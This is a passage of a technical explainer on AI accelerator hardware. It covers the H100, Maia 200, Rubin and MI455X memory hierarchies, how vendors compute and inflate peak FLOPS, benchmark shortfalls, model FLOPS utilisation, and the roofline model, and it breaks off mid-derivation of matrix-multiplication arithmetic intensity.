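# How memory bandwidth limits AI accelerators, and why peak FLOPS figures mislead

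## What an accelerator does and where its data sits

An AI accelerator is a processor for running neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and machine translation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Microsoft and Amazon also design their own chips. Makers advertise accelerators mainly by peak FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a chip would perform per second if every arithmetic unit did useful work on every clock cycle. Specification sheets also list memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between the chip and its off-chip memory. A chip's delivered throughput, the useful work it completes per second on a real job, depends on both figures and on the job.

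### Matrix multiplication, FLOPs and FLOPS

A neural network consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Nearly all of the combining is matrix multiplication. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

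A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a table of weights by a list of inputs, the chip multiplies each weight in a row by the matching input and adds up the products to get one number of the output, then repeats this for every row. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs about 34 million multiplications and additions for a single list of inputs. For 4,096 lists that arrive together, the total is about 140 billion, according to *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a primer from the Belgian chip research institute imec.

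Each of those multiplications or additions is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The plural, FLOPs, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which is the number of operations per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so a job of one trillion FLOPs takes it at least a millisecond. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that training Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A single H100 running at its peak the whole time would have needed about two hundred years.

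Much of an ordinary processor's work is fetching instructions and operands for each multiplication. A matrix unit avoids most of this work. In a TPU, it consists of thousands of multiply-accumulators, small circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum, each wired directly to its neighbours. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* calls this arrangement a systolic array. The chip first loads weights into the grid, one per cell, then streams the inputs across. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and sends the result to the cell below. Finished sums emerge at the edge, and the partial sums never go to memory. Once full, a 128 by 128 grid completes 16,384 multiply-adds, or 32,768 FLOPs, on every clock cycle. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's TPUs, says that a 256 by 256 grid reuses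 the data it fetches more than a hundred times.

Nvidia's matrix units, called Tensor Cores, are smaller and more numerous. The H100 has 528 of them, four in each of its 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are mostly self-contained processors with a little memory of their own.

### The path of one weight

A weight in a 16-bit format takes up two bytes. Before the job starts, those bytes sit in High Bandwidth Memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies in the same package as the processor but on separate pieces of silicon. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, and NVIDIA's datasheet lists its bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s. All the memory between HBM and the arithmetic units is SRAM, which is on the processor die and is much faster but much smaller.

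When the calculation reaches the weight, the H100 copies it from HBM along with a block of its neighbours. The block passes through the L2 cache, 50 MB that all the SMs share, into the shared memory of one SM, which holds 228 KiB (about 31 MB over the whole chip). *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined bandwidth of the shared memories as 31 TB/s (128 bytes per clock cycle × 132 SMs × 1.83 GHz). From shared memory, data can move to the registers, 256 KiB in each SM for the numbers in immediate use. On the H100 a weight can skip the registers, because the newest matrix instructions read directly from shared memory, but the running sums stay in registers either way. After the Tensor Core multiplies by the weight, the next block overwrites the copy. The original remains in HBM, and the H100 usually has to copy it again the next time the model needs it.

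The number of multiplications a chip does with each number it fetches depends on the job. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) timed large matrix multiplications on the H800, a close relative of the H100. The chip multiplied each block from one matrix by 128 rows of the other, so it used every number in the block in 128 multiplications before discarding it. They ran the test with and without the chip's dedicated copying engine, which changed how data reached the Tensor Cores but not the cores themselves. On the largest matrices, speed levelled off near 600 trillion FLOPS with the engine and near 450 trillion without it.

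Luo and colleagues also measured latency, the delay before a single number arrives. It was about 30 clock cycles from shared memory, roughly 260 to 500 from the L2 cache, and 656 (a little under 0.4 microseconds) from HBM. In a large multiplication, the chip can hide most of this delay by requesting blocks well before it needs them, and then bandwidth matters more than latency.

The H100's on-chip bandwidth figures are less settled than its HBM figure. Shah and colleagues give 12 TB/s for the L2 cache. Luo and colleagues measured 4,472 bytes per clock cycle on the H800, or about 8 TB/s, but their card had fewer SMs than the H100 and a slower clock, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the cards. *FlashSampling* (2026) gives a single figure of over 100 TB/s for registers and SRAM together. Shared memory supplies only 31 TB/s, so most of that must belong to the registers.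 All these on-chip figures should be treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Microsoft's Maia 200, which the company described in January 2026, has the same general layout with different proportions. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) lists 216 GB of HBM at 7 TB/s and 272 MB of SRAM in two tiers. A weight moves from HBM to a cluster's SRAM, then to the SRAM of one tile in that cluster, and then into the tile's matrix unit. Software controls what stays in both SRAM tiers, whereas the H100's L2 cache fills automatically. Signal65, an analyst firm, gives the SRAM bandwidth as 80 TB/s in its *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026).

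| Level | H100: capacity | H100: bandwidth | Maia 200: capacity | Maia 200: bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 216 GB | 7 TB/s |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | 8–12 TB/s | – | – |
| SRAM close to the matrix units | 31 MB | 31 TB/s | 272 MB (both tiers) | 80 TB/s |
| Registers | 35 MB | over 100 TB/s | – | – |
| Links to other chips, each way | – | 0.45 TB/s | – | 1.4 TB/s |

On both the Maia 200 and the H100, nearby SRAM has about ten times the bandwidth of HBM. *How to Think About TPUs*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives a factor of around 22 for Google's TPUs. The difference in capacity is much larger: SRAM holds about 800 times less than HBM on the Maia 200 and 2,600 times less on the H100. Llama 3 70B in a 16-bit format takes up 140 GB, roughly 500 times what the Maia 200 can hold on its die.

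### Links between chips

Those 140 GB do not fit in the HBM of one H100 either. Ma and Patterson note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that inference, which means running a trained model, once took a single chip in most data centres but now takes a multi-chip system because the weights have grown so large.

Two chips can split a multiplication by each taking half of the weight table and the matching half of the inputs. Each chip then produces a full set of outputs, but each output is only a partial sum. The chips must exchange and add these sums before the next layer can start. An exchange in which a group of chips combines or redistributes partial results is called a collective, and large models require collectives constantly.

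Data travels between chips over dedicated links, through transceiver circuits (SerDes) at the edge of the die. Nvidia's link is NVLink, which the H100's datasheet lists at 900 GB/s. That figure combines both directions, so a chip can send at 450 GB/s, about a seventh of the rate at which it reads its HBM. The H100's connection to the host computer is slower, at 128 GB/s counting both directions. Nvidia lists its newer GPU, Rubin, at 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 22 TB/s of HBM bandwidth. Microsoft's Maia 200 sends at 1.4 TB/s, a fifth of its HBM rate. Microsoft wires these chips directly together in groups of four and uses Ethernet switches to connect up to 6,144 of them.

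### What a language model does with the chip

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The number format sets how many bits each weight takes up. At 16 bits, 70 billion weights take 140 GB; at 8 bits they take 70 GB, and at 4 bits 35 GB, plus a little for scale factors. Using fewer bits leaves less data to store and move. It also raises the arithmetic rate, since a chip can do more small multiplications than large ones in the same area. The H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the Maia 200 eight times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 4 quadrillion FLOPS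 for 16-bit work, 17.5 quadrillion for 8-bit training and 35 quadrillion for 4-bit training, so a FLOPS figure without its format is close to meaningless. Fewer bits also mean less precision. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, which is why groups of weights share a scale factor. Patel and Singh report that good methods compress weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, are harder to compress, because in larger models a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest.

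Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage of existing text, the training software compares the prediction with the real token, and a backward pass through the layers works out how to adjust each weight. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Because the text already exists, the chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Besides the weights, it has to keep in memory the stored activations and the optimizer state, which is the running statistics that guide each adjustment (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*).

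Inference, which leaves the weights unchanged, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of its answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one per pass, and in an ordinary model each pass uses all the weights again.

At each layer, the model also computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores them so the model does not have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, Patel and Singh calculate that it takes 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB after 128,000.

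Batch size is the number of requests the chip processes in one step. Once the chip has loaded a weight into a matrix unit, it can use that weight for every request in the batch, but each request has its own KV cache, and the chip has to store and read all of them.

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a model that divides many of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Ma and Patterson note that DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts. The older and smaller Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them for any one token. Using fewer weights per token reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. At 16 bits each, Mixtral's weights take up 93 GB, again more than one H100 holds.

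Someone choosing hardware has to estimate from a specification sheet how much work a chip will do per second on a particular job, defined by the model, its format, the prompt length and the number of users. Peak FLOPS is the upper limit. Dividing it by memory bandwidth gives the ridge point, which is the number of FLOPs per byte a job needs to be able to reach that limit. Three things can keep the chip below its peak. The first is off-chip bandwidth, the rate at which HBM supplies bytes. The second is on-chip capacity, because data that does not fit in SRAM has to be read from HBM again at the next use. The third applies when a model spans several chips, because the links between them can also leave the matrix units idle.

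## How the peak FLOPS figure is made, and how much of it compute-heavy work reaches

A chip's maker calculates its peak FLOPS figure rather than measuring it. The figure is the number of matrix units multiplied by the operations each can do per clock cycle and by the clock speed.

### The H100's 989 TFLOPS

On 16-bit numbers, each of the H100's 528 Tensor Cores does 512 multiply-adds, or 1,024 FLOPs, per clock cycle. For the purpose of the calculation, the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second (1.83 GHz):

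528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion FLOPS

A trillion FLOPS is a teraFLOPS (TFLOPS), and a thousand of those make a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS).

The number of Tensor Cores depends on the version of the chip. In its launch post on the H100's architecture, NVIDIA (2022) counts 144 SMs on the full die, of which the standard H100 uses 132. A lower-power version, on a PCIe card that plugs into an ordinary server, uses 114 and so has 456 Tensor Cores.

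Which clock speed to use is more a matter of choice, because a chip varies its speed from moment to moment. Entries for Linpack, the benchmark behind the best-known ranking of supercomputers, use different speeds for the same chip. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, Nvidia calculated the peak from 1,305 MHz, the speed the chip could hold at its power limit, although its maximum was 1,410 MHz. The supercomputer builder HPE Cray used the base clock, 1,095 MHz. A lower clock gives a lower peak, which makes the same measured result look more efficient.

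### Sparsity and smaller number formats

NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit work, twice the figure just calculated, and marks the row with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explains the asterisk in a footnote to an H100 datasheet, which rounds the rate to 2,000 TFLOPS. The figures assume sparsity and are half as large without it.

Sparsity here means a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The chip stores only the other two values and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero, so the job finishes in up to half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, although the Tensor Cores do no more arithmetic per second than they do without sparsity.

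A trained network does not normally have its zeros in this pattern. Someone has to set half the weights to zero and often train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. A model without the pattern runs at the dense rate, which includes only operations the chip performs.

Smaller number formats also raise the figure, but the H100 does work twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. With sparsity included, its 8-bit figure is 3,958 TFLOPS, four times its dense 16-bit rate, from the same Tensor Cores at the same clock speed. The 989 on Nvidia's product page is the rate with sparsity for TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, rather than the dense 16-bit rate. The dense TF32 rate is about 495.

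NVIDIA rated a group of 256 linked H100s at one exaFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) and labeled the figure as sparse 8-bit compute. The same chips have a peak of about 253 PFLOPS in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

A fair comparison of two chips uses each chip's dense rate for a single GPU, in the number format the job will run in. The format matters because a model that runs in 16 bits gains nothing from a chip's 4-bit peak.

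### Nvidia Rubin and AMD MI455X

NVIDIA advertises Rubin, one of the two leading GPUs of 2026, with "up to 50 petaflops" of 4-bit performance. In the footnotes to its product page, NVIDIA marks that figure as sparse and the lower ones, including the 35 PFLOPS for 4-bit training, as dense. The sparse 4-bit figure is only about 43% higher than the dense one, so halving it, which is the right correction for an H100, would give 25 PFLOPS and understate Rubin's dense rate.

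AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and lists it at 40.3 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, 20.1 in 8-bit and 5 in 16-bit. It separately lists 10.1 PFLOPS for 16-bit with structured sparsity. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) confirms that the 4-bit figure is dense.

AMD's number can be rebuilt in the same way as the H100's. The chip has 256 workgroup processors, AMD's counterpart to SMs, and a maximum clock of 2.4 GHz. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* gives 65,536 4-bit operations per cycle for each processor:

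256 × 65,536 × 2.4 billion ≈ 40.3 quadrillion FLOPS

The article also gives 8,192 operations per cycle for each of the processor's four matrix units, which totals half of 65,536. The two figures are consistent if the 8,192 operations are multiply-adds, each counted as two FLOPs.

| PFLOPS for one GPU | H100 | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1.98 | – | 10.1 |
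| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 | – | – |
| 4-bit, dense | – | 35 | 40.3 |
| 4-bit, sparse | – | 50 | – |

Jon Peddie Research compares the headline figures, which are 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin and 40 for the MI455X. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* uses Rubin's dense figure of 35 instead. On a dense basis, the MI455X is about 15% ahead at 4 and 8 bits and about 25% ahead at 16 bits. The 4-bit formats still differ in ways that can affect accuracy, since Nvidia's NVFP4 has one scale factor for every 16 values and AMD's MXFP4 has one for every 32.

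Comparisons between generations have the same problem. AMD says the MI455X's 8-bit rate is four times that of the older MI355X, but the table in Tom's Hardware shows only a doubling, from 10 PFLOPS to 20.1. The most likely explanation is that the MI355X's 10 PFLOPS figure includes sparsity.

Rubin's sparse rate may be easier to reach than the H100's because software can apply the pattern to activations while the model runs. In attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, Nvidia says the chip first calculates all the comparison scores densely, then compresses them into the two-in-four pattern. Later stages process only the scores that remain. At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia said most models need no changes or further training and that operators turn the feature on with a flag, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).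 Nvidia supported this with its own benchmark scores, which stayed close to the dense ones, and a pair of near-identical images that ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". Until others have tested the feature on their own models, 35 PFLOPS is the safer figure to plan with.

### Large matrix multiplications on real chips

A large matrix multiplication should come close to the peak. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 trillion FLOPs, or 1.11 milliseconds on an H100 at its peak. Reading both matrices from HBM and writing the result moves about 400 MB, which takes 0.12 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. Moving the data takes about a ninth as long as the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth should rarely hold up the Tensor Cores.

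Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), of the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, measured how close chips come to their peak FLOPS in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. They spent five months comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 with AMD's MI300X, launched in late 2023. Besides the 8,192-square case, they tested four matrix shapes from Meta's training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They filled the matrices with normally distributed random numbers, which resemble the weights and activations of real networks. They ran each multiplication many times, cleared the cache between runs so that no run could reuse data from the previous one, and reported the median speed.

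| | Peak (TFLOPS) | Measured (TFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989.5 | about 720 | 73% |
| MI300X, 16-bit | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | about 1,280 | 65% |
| MI300X, 8-bit | 2,615 | about 990 | 38% |

The MI300X has a 32% higher 16-bit peak than the H100 but was 14% slower. At 8 bits it was 22% slower. Ranking the two chips by peak FLOPS would have put them in the wrong order, even using dense figures for the same format.

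A rival benchmark at the time showed the MI300X nearly matching the H100. Patel and colleagues objected that it did not clear the cache between runs and reported the fastest run instead of a typical one. A chip's speed varies during a test, so the fastest run overstates the speed a long job will get.

In the H800 test by Luo and colleagues, which used a smaller and slower card, throughput levelled off somewhat lower, near 600 TFLOPS. None of these results comes near 989 TFLOPS, and memory bandwidth is not the main reason.

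### Power and the data in the matrices

Part of the shortfall comes from drops in clock speed. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, a user reported about 400 TFLOPS from a card with a listed peak of 756. During the test, the card drew its limit of 350 watts and its clock dropped to 1 GHz. When the user filled the matrices with zeros, the clock rose to 1.75 GHz and the card exceeded 700 TFLOPS.

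With 456 Tensor Cores at 1,024 FLOPs per cycle each, the card could do at most 467 TFLOPS at 1 GHz and 817 at 1.75 GHz. The user got about 86% of the maximum in both tests, so although the readings are rounded, the fall in clock speed seems to account for nearly all the difference between the results. The listed 756 TFLOPS corresponds to a clock of about 1.62 GHz, so the card can briefly run faster than the clock speed its official peak is based on.

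Zeros help because of how a chip uses power. Each time a transistor or wire switches between 0 and 1, it uses a little energy. Engineers approximate this part of a chip's consumption as

power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where activity is the share of the circuit that switches in a cycle. When a chip reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed, and usually its voltage, until consumption fits. Multiplying zeros by zeros switches very little, so the chip can stay at a high clock.

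Less extreme data has a smaller effect in the same direction. Horace He (2024) found this by accident, as he describes in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices through the usual PyTorch software ran at 258 TFLOPS, 83% of the GPU's peak. The test program for CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library of matrix routines, reached 288 TFLOPS. It was 12% faster because it had filled its matrices with whole numbers, whose bit patterns are more regular than those of random fractions. On the same data, the advantage disappeared.

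The test code, posted under the name Chillee (2024), lets others repeat the experiment. One script multiplies matrices filled with random numbers, repeated twos, mostly regular bits, or zeros, running the tests in shuffled order, and prints the median speed for each kind. Another runs an H100 at power limits from 150 to 500 watts and steps the clock down from 1.98 GHz to find where speed starts to fall. At 1.98 GHz, the formula for the H100's peak would give about 1,070 TFLOPS, so on undemanding data an H100 could in principle exceed its official peak.

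In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100 thousands of times, changing only the values. Power use varied by up to 38%. The spread of the random numbers made little difference, but power use fell when the matrices contained many zeros, or when their values came from a small set, had similar bits, or were sorted by size. In sorted matrices, however, adding zeros raised power use until they made up 30 to 40% of the values, after which it fell.

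The study does not show the effect on speed, because the researchers chose a matrix size that would not make the A100 throttle, and each multiplication took almost the same time whatever the data. But it helps explain the forum user's result, since a chip already at its power limit has to lower its clock when the data makes it draw more power. The main trends also held on an H100 and an older V100. Gregersen and colleagues hypothesize that bit switching causes the differences in power use, but they found that power use tracked bit similarity only loosely, so the exact mechanism is less certain than the effect.

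A benchmark on zeros or other regular data therefore overstates how fast a chip will run in training. A hot room also slows a chip, as demanding data does. While training Llama 3 405B, Meta saw throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day because higher midday temperatures changed the GPUs' clock speeds.

The power penalty for the newest chips is hard to predict from their specifications. AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power consumption, which ServeTheHome puts above 2 kilowatts. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin GPUs at 2 zettaFLOPS (two million PFLOPS), which is 40,000 GPUs times the sparse 50 PFLOPS. But NVIDIA also says its power-management software fits up to 40% more GPUs into a given power budget by running them at "energy-efficient operating points", with minimal impact on performance. That impact has not yet been measured for dense matrix work, which draws the most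 power.

### Shapes and software

Matrix shapes can also reduce speed. A GPU cuts the output of a multiplication into rectangular blocks and gives each SM one block at a time. If a job has 132 equal blocks, the H100's 132 SMs finish them in one round. A job with 133 blocks needs a second round in which 131 SMs are idle, so utilisation drops to about half.

Large matrices lose much less. With blocks of 128 by 256, an 8,192-square output has 2,048 blocks, enough to fill 15.5 rounds. The chip has to run 16, so it loses about 3%. Blocks that extend past the edge of the matrix also waste some work, which is one reason model designers favour dimensions that are multiples of 128. According to *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply*, the alignment of data in memory and the version of the maths library can also slow a multiplication.

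Patel and colleagues attribute much of AMD's gap to software. AMD had two libraries for matrix multiplication, one of them better optimised for the MI300X. For months in 2024, two common PyTorch commands that do the same calculation used different libraries, and the command most programs relied on used the slower one. A library also has to select from many algorithms for each matrix shape. Nvidia's usually selected a good one, but AMD's selected a poor one for most shapes unless the user spent an hour or two tuning it. Users had to repeat the tuning after changing the model.

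AMD's 620 TFLOPS in the benchmark came from a software package that an AMD engineer had put together for the test and that took about five hours to build. AMD's publicly released software was slower still, while Nvidia's result came from a standard release.

Some of this has since changed, and the December 2024 percentages are not permanent properties of the chips. Even before the article came out, an experimental AMD software build overtook the H100 and H200 in 16-bit training tests based on Llama 3 8B and a four-layer version of Llama 3 70B, although it lost on two other models. Shah and colleagues also raised the H100's speed on attention from about 35% of its 16-bit peak to as much as 75% by rewriting the software routine.

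In its newer Rubin chip, NVIDIA doubled the amount of data a Tensor Core processes in each step of a matrix multiplication, so a calculation that took four steps on the previous generation takes two. This reduces the overhead between steps, particularly when many GPUs share a model and each has only a thin slice of the matrix. AMD rebuilt its core design for the MI455X. Both chips need new libraries and have new power limits, so neither the H100's 73% nor the MI300X's 47% is a reliable guide to the share of peak FLOPS they will reach.

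### Model FLOPS utilisation

A training run consists of more than matrix multiplications, and its efficiency is lower than theirs. The usual measure is model FLOPS utilisation (MFU), the FLOPs the model's mathematics requires per second of running time as a share of peak FLOPS:

MFU = (FLOPs per token × tokens per second per chip) ÷ peak FLOPS per chip

The numerator of MFU counts only the operations the model's mathematics requires. To save memory, many training programs discard activations and calculate them again during the backward pass. The chip performs these extra operations, but MFU doesn't count them.

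Patel and colleagues give a formula for the FLOPs per token. The main term is six times the number of weights, leaving out the table that turns input tokens into numbers, because the chip looks values up there instead of multiplying. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight in the forward pass, and twice as much in the backward pass. The other term covers attention:

12 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × sequence length × density

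Density is the share of token pairs that the model compares. An ordinary language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so the density is about one half.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads of size 128, and about 69.5 billion weights outside the input table. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, the weights account for 417 billion FLOPs per token and attention for 32 billion, about 449 billion in all. If a cluster trains this model at 900 tokens per second per H100, each chip does 404 trillion useful FLOPs per second. Its peak is 989 trillion, so its MFU is 41%.

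MFU depends on which operations are counted and which peak they are divided by. Counting every pair of tokens raises the same run's MFU from 41% to 44%. Dividing by the sparse peak on Nvidia's product page would lower the 41% to 20%. Even specialists at SemiAnalysis mistakenly counted all the weights at first, including the input table, and had to correct their test program and rerun their benchmarks.

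Meta reported values in this range for training Llama 3 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 43% on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with sequences of 131,072 tokens. Later figures from the same generation of hardware are similar. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reported 39% for training on 2,048 H800s, or 44% when the count includes attention between every pair of tokens.

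DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits but calculated its 39% MFU against the chip's 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, the figure would be about 19%. Both percentages are correct, but anyone comparing DeepSeek's MFU with that of Meta's 16-bit run needs to know which peak was used. Switching to 8 bits can make training faster yet lower its MFU if the calculation also switches to the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, and training speed less than doubles.

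NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs, the previous generation. Because Rubin is a faster chip, it could meet this projection with either a higher or a lower MFU than Blackwell.

### Where training time goes, and how little of it goes to waiting for HBM

In the worked example, the H100 delivers 404 of a possible 989 TFLOPS. If the multiplications run at about 720 TFLOPS, as in the matrix benchmark, the useful arithmetic takes roughly 56% of the running time and everything else takes the other 44%. This split is rough because attention runs at a different speed.

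Much of the other work is communication between chips. Chips that share a layer exchange partial sums, and groups of chips that train on different text have to combine their weight adjustments. Software can overlap some of this communication with arithmetic, but not all of it. When Patel and colleagues trained models across two servers, the H100s were 10 to 25% faster than the MI300Xs, and the gap grows with more servers.

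Chips also lose time waiting when they hold different layers of the model. The last chips have nothing to do until the first batch of text has passed through the earlier layers, and the first chips sit idle while the last ones finish. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. In DeepSeek's run, they took up about two seconds of each 20-second training step.

When tens of thousands of Meta's GPUs stopped at the same time to save a copy of the model or wait for a collective, the data centre's power consumption changed abruptly by tens of megawatts. Failures waste more time, which an MFU measured during normal running does not include. Most of these losses get worse in larger clusters because of the links between chips.

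Some of the remaining work is slow because it includes arithmetic that the Tensor Cores do not do. Attention needs an exponential for each score, and other circuits calculate those. NVIDIA doubled or quadrupled Rubin's speed on exponentials, depending on the format, because faster Tensor Cores would otherwise sit idle until the exponentials were ready.

Waiting for HBM accounts for only a small part of the loss. In the Llama shapes from the SemiAnalysis benchmark, one side of the multiplication is usually 16,384 tokens long, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens. Even for the shape with the least arithmetic per byte, reading and writing the matrices once would take about a third as long as the arithmetic would at peak speed. The H200 provides a more direct test because it has the same arithmetic peak as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth (4.8 TB/s instead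 of 3.35). In the 16-bit matrix benchmark, both chips reached about 720 TFLOPS.

Large-scale training is therefore mostly compute-bound, so memory bandwidth does not always limit AI chips. Extra bandwidth can still help a little, because some steps do only a few operations on each number they read. These include normalisation, which rescales activations between the large multiplications, and the optimizer's weight updates. Patel and colleagues found that the H200 outperformed the H100 in 8-bit training, where faster arithmetic leaves less time to fetch data, though the H200's larger memory, which allows bigger batches, may also have contributed.

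## The roofline test: arithmetic or memory

The H200's extra memory bandwidth made no difference to large 16-bit matrix multiplications, but it can speed up other jobs by up to 43%. The roofline model gives a first estimate of whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a job, using only four numbers: the chip's peak FLOPS, its memory bandwidth, the FLOPs the job does, and the bytes it moves to or from memory.

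### Deriving the test

Take a job that does F FLOPs and moves D bytes between the chip and its HBM. The arithmetic takes at least F ÷ peak seconds, and moving the data takes at least D ÷ bandwidth seconds. A chip can do both at once, fetching the next block of weights while it multiplies by the current one. At best, then, the job takes as long as the slower of the two:

time ≥ max(F ÷ peak, D ÷ bandwidth)

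Delivered throughput is F divided by the time, so

delivered FLOPS ≤ min(peak, (F ÷ D) × bandwidth)

F ÷ D is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it does for each byte it moves. When the intensity is low, the bandwidth term is the smaller one and the job is memory-bound. Doubling the bandwidth then doubles the ceiling, and doubling the peak changes nothing. When the intensity is high, the job is compute-bound and the reverse holds. The changeover comes where intensity × bandwidth equals the peak, which is at an intensity of peak ÷ bandwidth, the chip's ridge point. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

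989 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion ≈ 295 FLOPs per byte

A job that does 100 FLOPs per byte can reach at most 335 TFLOPS on an H100, about a third of the peak. A job that does 600 FLOPs per byte can in principle reach the full 989 TFLOPS using about half the memory bandwidth. On a graph of maximum throughput against arithmetic intensity, the line slopes upward to the ridge point and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof.

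### Ridge points of newer chips

The table gives ridge points for the H100 and three chips from 2025 and 2026, all calculated from dense peaks.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 8 | 313 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 23.3 | 215 | 863 | 1,730 |

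The table uses dense peak rates because sparse ones would distort the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* lists the MI355X at 5 PFLOPS for 16-bit work, but that figure includes sparsity, and the dense rate is 2.5 PFLOPS. Using the sparse figure would double the ridge point to 625 FLOPs per byte. The table also halves the chip's listed 8-bit rate, to 5 PFLOPS.

Nvidia cut Rubin's specified memory bandwidth during 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s at the chip's launch in January. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had edited the specification, and Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported that the NVLink figure also fell,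 from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, while the arithmetic rates stayed the same. The cut in memory bandwidth raised Rubin's 16-bit ridge point from 182 to 208 and lowered the ceiling for every memory-bound job by 13%, but a comparison of peak FLOPS would not have shown any change. On memory-bound jobs, the MI455X's advantage over Rubin grew from 6% to 21%.

At 16 bits, the two 2026 chips have lower ridge points than the H100, so a job needs less arithmetic per byte to keep them busy. At 8 and 4 bits, their ridge points are much higher. But a job in a smaller format also moves fewer bytes, so its intensity rises too, and a fair comparison of formats has to account for the job's intensity as well as the ridge point.

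### The arithmetic intensity of a matrix multiplication

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns produces n² outputs. Each output takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the whole job takes 2n³ FLOPs. The chip has to read both matrices and write the result, which is 3n² numbers. With b bytes per number, the intensity is

2n³ ÷ (3n² × b) = 2n ÷ 3b

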